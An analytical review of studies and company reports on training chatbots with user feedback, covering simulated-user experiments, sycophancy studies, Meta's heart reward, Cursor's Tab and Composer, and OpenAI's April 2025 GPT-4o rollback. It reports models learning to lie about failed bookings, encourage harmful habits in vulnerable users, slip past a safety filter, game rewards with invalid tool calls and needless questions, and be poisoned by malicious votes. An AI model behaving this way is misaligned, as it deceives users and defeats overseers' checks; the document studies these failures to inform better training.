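To test whether training on approval makes an assistant more useful, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the rater may not. Some simulate such cases with invented users, train a model on those users' ratings and record how its behaviour changes. This shows what optimising for approval can produce. Others show real people an affirming or a critical reply and ask them to rate it, which shows what people reward. Neither design measures how often these effects occur in live products.

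### Four settings with simulated users

The simulation work began with *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the Llama model never saw the same one twice during training.

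In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a language model told to take the user's perspective rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings, and the updated model then held new conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version, since a company would probably choose that one.

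| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for what the user already wanted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the user wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning an error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or question whether the user should go |
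| Advice on actions: the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well, except that it tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers because KTO only reinforces replies that the model happens to produce and doesn't search for tricks, so slight differences between ordinary replies must have been enough to start the change. A simpler method, which only imitated the best-rated conversations, led to similar behaviour more slowly. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour more to the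 feedback than to the training method.

The behaviour sometimes spread to other tasks. A model trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings. When the researchers let a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a reviewer who relied on it would have seen encouragement to gamble presented as good for the user.

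### How the model singled out a few users

In these first runs, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would reward honest advice, so Williams and colleagues created a mixed population. Some users rated harmful encouragement highly, while others preferred sound advice. Background notes, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, described the users who rewarded harmful encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

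Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others properly. This pleased both groups, whereas sound advice for everyone would have displeased the vulnerable users and harmful encouragement for everyone would have displeased the rest.

The model also learned to target vulnerable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced it with a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by how the conversation went. It made more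 mistakes in this test, where 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

A model can therefore learn to vary its behaviour according to anything that correlates with ratings. If programmers who mention a deadline tend to reward reassurance, a coding assistant could learn to play down bugs for them and report bugs normally to everyone else. This would hardly change the developer's averages. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

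Curated training data offer some protection here, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, such as not checking facts. Williams and colleagues note that the protection weakens when annotators have their own conversations with the model, because they then reveal something about themselves.

### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

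Williams and colleagues first added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. These examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was safer. The safety examples probably taught the model to behave well on similar prompts, while the ratings continued to reward harmful encouragement in therapy conversations.

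The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried guiding it with a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The AI judge could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding an error counts as deception, but it missed this subtler behaviour. Users would also be less likely to notice it, since they would have no missing ticket to discover later.

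In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. After filtering, users' ratings still determine which of the remaining conversations count as good. If users give the highest ratings to the most encouraging replies that pass the filter, each round of training pushes the model closer to the limit of what the filter allows.

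Another approach is to change the reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained to change people's beliefs. Rewarding only the size of the change substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward didn't distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. Combining guidance on persuasive strategies, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded could make the models better behaved and more persuasive. For a chatbot, this would mean scoring honesty alongside approval during training, which requires a judge that can recognise dishonesty, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise it in the booking task.

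### The objection that the users weren't real

A language model told to act like a gullible person may not rate replies the way gullible people do. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and risky actions tend to turn out well for the user. They ran no tests with real users because repeatedly releasing new versions and collecting ratings would have been expensive, and because settings like these raise ethical problems.

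They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The result with 2% of users also makes the objection harder to defend, because a critic has to argue that hardly any users give exploitable ratings. They also cite a study from about the same time by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that models trained with RLHF could mislead real human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

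This is a good reply to the claim that the behaviour couldn't happen in practice. It is most convincing for bookings, because even a user who isn't gullible may be pleased to hear that a booking succeeded if they can't see that it failed.

The simulation may still exaggerate how quickly or how far a model changes. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with highly predictable simulated users to one trained with more varied users. The agent with the predictable users earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate benchmark, so part of its success came from learning the simulator's habits. Williams and colleagues used one small model to play nearly all their users. Real users differ more from one another, which might slow this kind of learning. The experiments also used conversations of only one or two turns. Attempts with up to ten turns were too unstable to produce noticeably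 more harm, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot would learn to influence people gradually, as in the theoretical example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

### Tests on other and newer models

Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment on Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again rose significantly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used two somewhat newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty invented people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages and explained their thinking. In one version of the training, the model learned to write the more popular message and also to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content:

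| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen3-8B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election messages with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Election messages with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
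| Social media posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell after training even though the audience liked the posts more, so seeking approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. Most of the increases are small. Qwen produced about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand, and the 188.6% increase in disinformation that El and Zou highlight is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. These changes are much milder than those in therapy talk, where the simulated users directly rewarded harmful replies.

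El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers' preferences therefore matched real people's to some extent. Dishonesty can't explain much of this preference, however, because GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues trained an assistant on conversations with simulated users, some of them biased. A 10% share of biased users was enough to make the assistant significantly less honest on general tests of honesty, which check whether a model contradicts what it otherwise presents as true. This supports the finding that a minority of users can affect training. The models in the Williams study and in *Moloch's Bargain* were all small by current standards, so it is uncertain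 whether the largest commercial models would change in the same way.

### Which replies people prefer

What simulated users approve of depends on their instructions and training. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports experiments on what people prefer, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average the models did so 49% more often than people. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure is zero by design,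 since the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, but they got similar results with other human judges. The models also approved of 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. The table shows how the affirming reply changed average answers compared with the critical one.

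| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own quarrel, in a live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

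Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the affirming source more and were more willing to use it again (about 13% more in the live chat). Many described the affirming model as objective or fair. A friendly tone made no significant difference to their judgement of the quarrel. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

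A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives slightly different figures, with 1,604 participants and models approving 50% more often than people. The *Science* version added the 801-person experiment.

The study compares affirmation with criticism and has no neutral reply, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It therefore can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. In the live chats, no independent person had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions after a single session, and all the participants were in the United States. Still, people preferred the affirming reply even in the imagined quarrels,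 where the Reddit forum had judged their side to be in the wrong.

### Why a mild preference matters in training

Nobody trained a model on these participants' ratings, but developers collect the same kind of rating from users. Training can amplify a small preference, as it did earlier with the blunt and soft replies. With the same settings, if people chose an affirming reply over a critical one 55% of the time, the model would give the affirming reply about 88% of the time.

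Other common measures, such as how often people return, may not correct the mistake. They might also favour the affirming model, as OpenAI's A/B tests favoured its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Neither user approval nor return rates account for the effect on the person who never received an apology. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments make this plausible but don't show that training caused the behaviour of any of the 11 models.

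Curated training data may also favour affirmation. In the imagined quarrels, participants rated a reply to someone else's problem from that person's point of view, much as an annotator might, and still preferred affirmation. Unlike users of a live product, annotators can follow guidelines that tell them to reward honest criticism. Such guidelines could help, although the study didn't test any.

### A few malicious voters

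Unlike the users discussed so far, who rate replies sincerely, some may vote to change the model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with only an ordinary account could do this. The attacker in the experiments could choose what to ask and which answers to approve, but couldn't write the model's replies or see the training data.

A few hundred such votes were enough to change a model with 7 billion parameters. After training, it more often chose false statements, including invented financial news, in multiple-choice questions, and more often wrote insecure code. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem.

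The attack was less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With moderate numbers of malicious votes, the model usually reverted to its earlier answers about invented facts and news. Insecure code was an exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. The model was also vulnerable when trained with DPO instead of KTO, though the measured effect was smaller.

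Hillel and colleagues tested only one defence, diluting the malicious votes with more honest feedback, and it didn't help much. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. Even among 10,000 ordinary examples, 100 malicious votes had a strong effect, so a product with many honest users may still be vulnerable. The researchers suggest that this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does little to cancel them.

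The ordinary examples came from a public dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how an attack would work against a commercial system, which may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. Developers could limit any one account's influence or compare sensitive answers before and after each update. The study didn't test either measure, and it ends with a call for better defences.

### Ratings from people who know the outcome

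The shopping experiment described earlier suggests that ratings are more accurate when the judge knows the outcome. Besides the test with real shoppers, Liang and colleagues tracked how well simulated shoppers did during the chatbot's training.

They scored each purchase by whether it met the shopper's requirement. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest 8K model costs $800 scores 0.8. If no television in the shop has 8K resolution, the best advice is to buy nothing.

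When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, its ratings rose steadily while the shoppers' average score fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the judge knew even part of the outcome before rating, ratings and shoppers' scores rose together, and in the television example the chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions was suitable.

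The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Training on immediate ratings in the shop also made the model less accurate than before on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers to general questions, while training on the later ratings made it more accurate. Language models gave the ratings during training, so these results show what better-informed ratings can do when the rater understands the outcome and judges it sensibly.

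A later rating helps only if the relevant consequence has appeared by then. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, simulated users gave some ratings after they had acted. The risky action had felt good, so those ratings rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. For example, a person who tries smoking on a chatbot's advice may be satisfied a week later but regret it after twenty years.

Some people never see the consequence that would change their minds. A shopper can check a television's resolution, but someone who decides not to apologise after a quarrel doesn't find out how the other person would have responded. If the chatbot has also made the user surer of being right, the user may rate its advice just as highly a month later. The quarrel experiments were published in *Science* without follow-up ratings, so whether collecting ratings later would help in such cases is still untested.

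## Trials and failures in live products

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each described what happened when they trained a live product on its users' reactions. The users were real people using the products for their own reasons, so these cases avoid the main objection to the simulated-user experiments. But each company measured its own product and chose which figures to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. Only OpenAI's case also has a detailed outside account, by two journalists who interviewed OpenAI staff.

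### Meta's search for more hearts

Han and colleagues tried to get Meta's chatbot more hearts, or love reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because people who left hearts tended to come back. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

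The comparison controlled for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day. It still can't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, because people who already like the chatbot are more likely both to leave a heart and to return.

The heart classifier described earlier served as the reward model, and it predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also had it score replies to 10,000 fixed prompts from ten versions of the chat model that Meta had compared in A/B tests. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during the tests. However, none of those versions had been trained directly on the classifier's scores, and a model trained that way can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

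The researchers knew about some of these mistakes. The classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the problem.

### How the weights decide which reply wins

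Meta combined the heart classifier with two reward models built from annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive version.

Two replies with invented scores show why this last number matters. Each reply's total score is 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × love, where w is the weight on hearts.

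| | Helpfulness | Safety | Love | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Reply B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Reply A starts 0.10 ahead because it is more helpful and safer. Reply B's love score is 0.60 higher, so B overtakes A when the weight on that score, w, exceeds about 0.17 (0.10 / 0.60). Training would reinforce A at the moderate weight and B at the aggressive weight, although neither reply's helpfulness or safety score changes.

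Meta's training was less direct than this, because it optimised the three objectives on separate sets of prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning questions, the safety model those to hostile prompts, and the heart classifier those to prompts from ordinary use. On a prompt from ordinary use, B would beat A at any weight above zero, because only the heart classifier's score counted. The weight affected how strongly such wins changed the model relative to training on the other prompts.

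Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule and reward hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. In the invented example, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.75 would exclude B whatever its love score.

### The live test and the goodbyes

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the results with those of the researchers' other tests.

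| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

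The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, and more than 99.8% of replies still received none. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals of about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and about 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every reply as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance.

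Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Only differences between reward scores are meaningful, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size of the losses. If the gap between the baseline and the aggressive version were 0.25 on every prompt, the helpfulness model's scores would imply that annotators prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 52%. The paper's introduction presents a gain of up to 28% in hearts as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but that isn't true of the version that achieved this gain.

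The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People may want warmth in these conversations, so the extra hearts could reflect something of value there, but they are not evidence that the chatbot got better at tasks such as explaining a bug.

The aggressive version also began to overuse sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" Hearts often marked the end of a chat in the training data, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so the model learned to end conversations. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said their day was going badly, the reply with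 the higher love score left out the question "What's on your mind?" and offered a list of resources.

Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and classified it as free of visible reward hacking. But its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, an increase more than half as large as the aggressive version's. The lower weight seems to have produced a weaker form of the same behaviour. They published no retention figures for the three versions, so the test doesn't show whether the people who left more hearts also came back more often.

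### Cursor's Tab model

Hearts are rare, but programmers react to almost every suggestion from Cursor's Tab model, which predicts their next edit. They accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on these reactions.

An unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer, and sometimes the code so far gives no clue to what comes next. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which found that Copilot used a separate filter to hide any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead built the decision into the reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the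 expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will make no suggestion below that point. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code. If the reward ignored size, the model could score well by suggesting only closing brackets and other text the programmer was about to type anyway.

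To keep the data on-policy, Cursor had to release each new version to users before calculating the next change, and in September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Programmers very likely value fewer interruptions. But they accept suggestions before they run the code, so the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the accepted code was any better.

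### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's agent, does larger jobs than Tab. It can read files, run commands and edit several parts of a program. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not, and that training on real use avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce.

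Cursor uses billions of tokens from conversations with the current version in each five-hour cycle, because individual reactions are noisy. Before releasing a new version, Cursor tests it, including on its own CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.

Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. The researchers give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't define how long an edit had to persist. The lower latency also makes the other two results harder to interpret, since people may complain less simply because the model is faster.

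Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. If Composer had written the exam-marks function, its edit could have counted as a success weeks before an empty list made the function crash. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks in the background. Feedback will then be less frequent, but the user will judge a complete result.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

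Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward, one of which involved the calls it makes to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task. If success scores 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor closed the loophole by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

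The other loophole was in the part of the reward based on Composer's edits. Composer couldn't lose anything for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but asking too many questions never lowered the reward, and without a correction the model would have edited far less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

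The same incentive is useful in Tab, because the programmer is better off seeing nothing when the model has no good suggestion. But when a programmer asks Composer for an edit, a needless question only delays it.

### Whether real users make reward hacking harder to sustain

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a loophole, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a successful cheat just looks like a higher score, whereas real users trying to get their work done will object, which makes each attempted hack a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must produce a better model.

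That condition is itself in doubt, and Cursor's two cases give the argument little support. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the model never learned from the annoyance. Needless questions may have annoyed users too, yet the reward kept encouraging them until staff intervened. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the second problem, and they don't report that users' complaints exposed either one.

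Monitoring also catches hacks in simulated training. Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests then check the result. Cursor acknowledged that creating so many tasks can cause unexpected reward hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company used automated monitoring tools to find and diagnose the problems. Cursor's published examples don't allow a fair test of the claim, which would compare how often hacks appear, and how long they last, in live and simulated training.

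A more defensible advantage of training on real use is that the model has no fake environment to recognise and exploit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and then try tricks there that it wouldn't use in production. Cursor tries to make its simulations as realistic as possible, which its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as central to Composer's training.

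Users can also misjudge whether a tool is helping them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in several large software projects. The developers estimated that Cursor made them 20% more productive, but tasks took 19% longer with it. A reward based on their satisfaction would not correct this slowdown. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current ones may well save time. It also measured speed, so it doesn't show how well developers judge individual edits.

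Users are therefore most likely to expose a hack they can recognise and dislike, and much less likely to expose one that hides an error or flatters them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The main events took less than two weeks.

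| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users |
| 26–27 April | Users complain of flattery; late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer review |

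In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct how OpenAI came to release the update. Engineers had made many candidate versions, kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. A version that staff called HH did best in these A/B tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

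Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. The team thought it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users excessively. OpenAI confirms that some of its expert testers had such doubts and that it released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. In its review, OpenAI calls this decision "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI had people's considered judgements of the model's behaviour but gave more weight to the test users' reactions.

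Complaints came quickly after the release. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the personality had become annoying, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes him as blaming "the last couple of" updates. Those updates included the version that OpenAI then restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI stayed with it to keep its improvements in maths, science and coding.

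### Several causes at once

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

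The invented replies A and B show how this can happen. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, B gains 0.06 on A, too little to overcome A's lead of 0.10. If the developer adds a second signal with the same weight that also favours B by 0.60, B gains another 0.06 and wins by 0.02. Either signal would have looked harmless if the developer had tested it alone. This example illustrates only the arithmetic, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and changes to memory and data may have worked in some other way.

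In its short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Both explanations are compatible with the longer review, and all three include user approval as part of the cause. OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time to find out how much user approval contributed, and it has published no such comparison.

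The earlier version also makes it harder to attribute the sycophancy to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. If GG was already sycophantic, the signal that OpenAI added in April can't have caused its sycophancy. Other user reactions may have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which ChatGPT users chose between two slightly different replies.

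### Why the tests looked good

In OpenAI's A/B tests, the update gained credit for some of the same reactions that its training had encouraged. Its results on fixed prompts also looked good, but none of the fixed-prompt tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rival developer Anthropic had had a test for sycophancy since 2022.

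Averages can also hide harm to a small share of users, as they did in the simulated therapy conversations. In an analysis after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. These signs don't show that the chatbot caused the problem, but if it did, ratings may not reveal it, because people who feel understood by a chatbot may well rate it highly.

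Public complaints led OpenAI to act within days. These complaints were also deployment feedback, and unlike a thumbs-down, they explained what was wrong. But they came from a self-selected group. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about the opposite problem, and their protests led OpenAI to restore the older model for paying subscribers. A developer who simply followed the loudest complaints would have removed the flattery in April and brought it back in August. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then, some users credited the model with helping them through a crisis, while 13 lawsuits linked ChatGPT to suicides and other serious harm.

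### The changes OpenAI promised

In its two statements, OpenAI promised several changes to how it reviews models and uses feedback:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was people's judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
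- It would give hands-on testing more influence on the final decision, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, and give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

The promise to let people's judgement block a release directly addresses the April mistake, because Model Behavior's doubts could then have stopped HH. The promise about long-term satisfaction depends on how OpenAI measures it. The obvious measure, return visits, favoured the sycophantic version, because users had returned to HH more often. Asking people later whether the advice had helped them would be better, within the limits described earlier.

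### Sycophancy and user ratings since 2025

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by generating replies to conversations resembling real use, scoring them for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of GPT-5's replies was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

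These figures are encouraging, and the measurement on live traffic is more convincing than a fixed test alone. But OpenAI called the live measurement preliminary and gave only the percentage decrease, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy still was. The company also trained the model to lower a sycophancy score. If the score used in testing misses the same kinds of flattery as the training score, a model could improve on the test while learning to flatter people in those ways.

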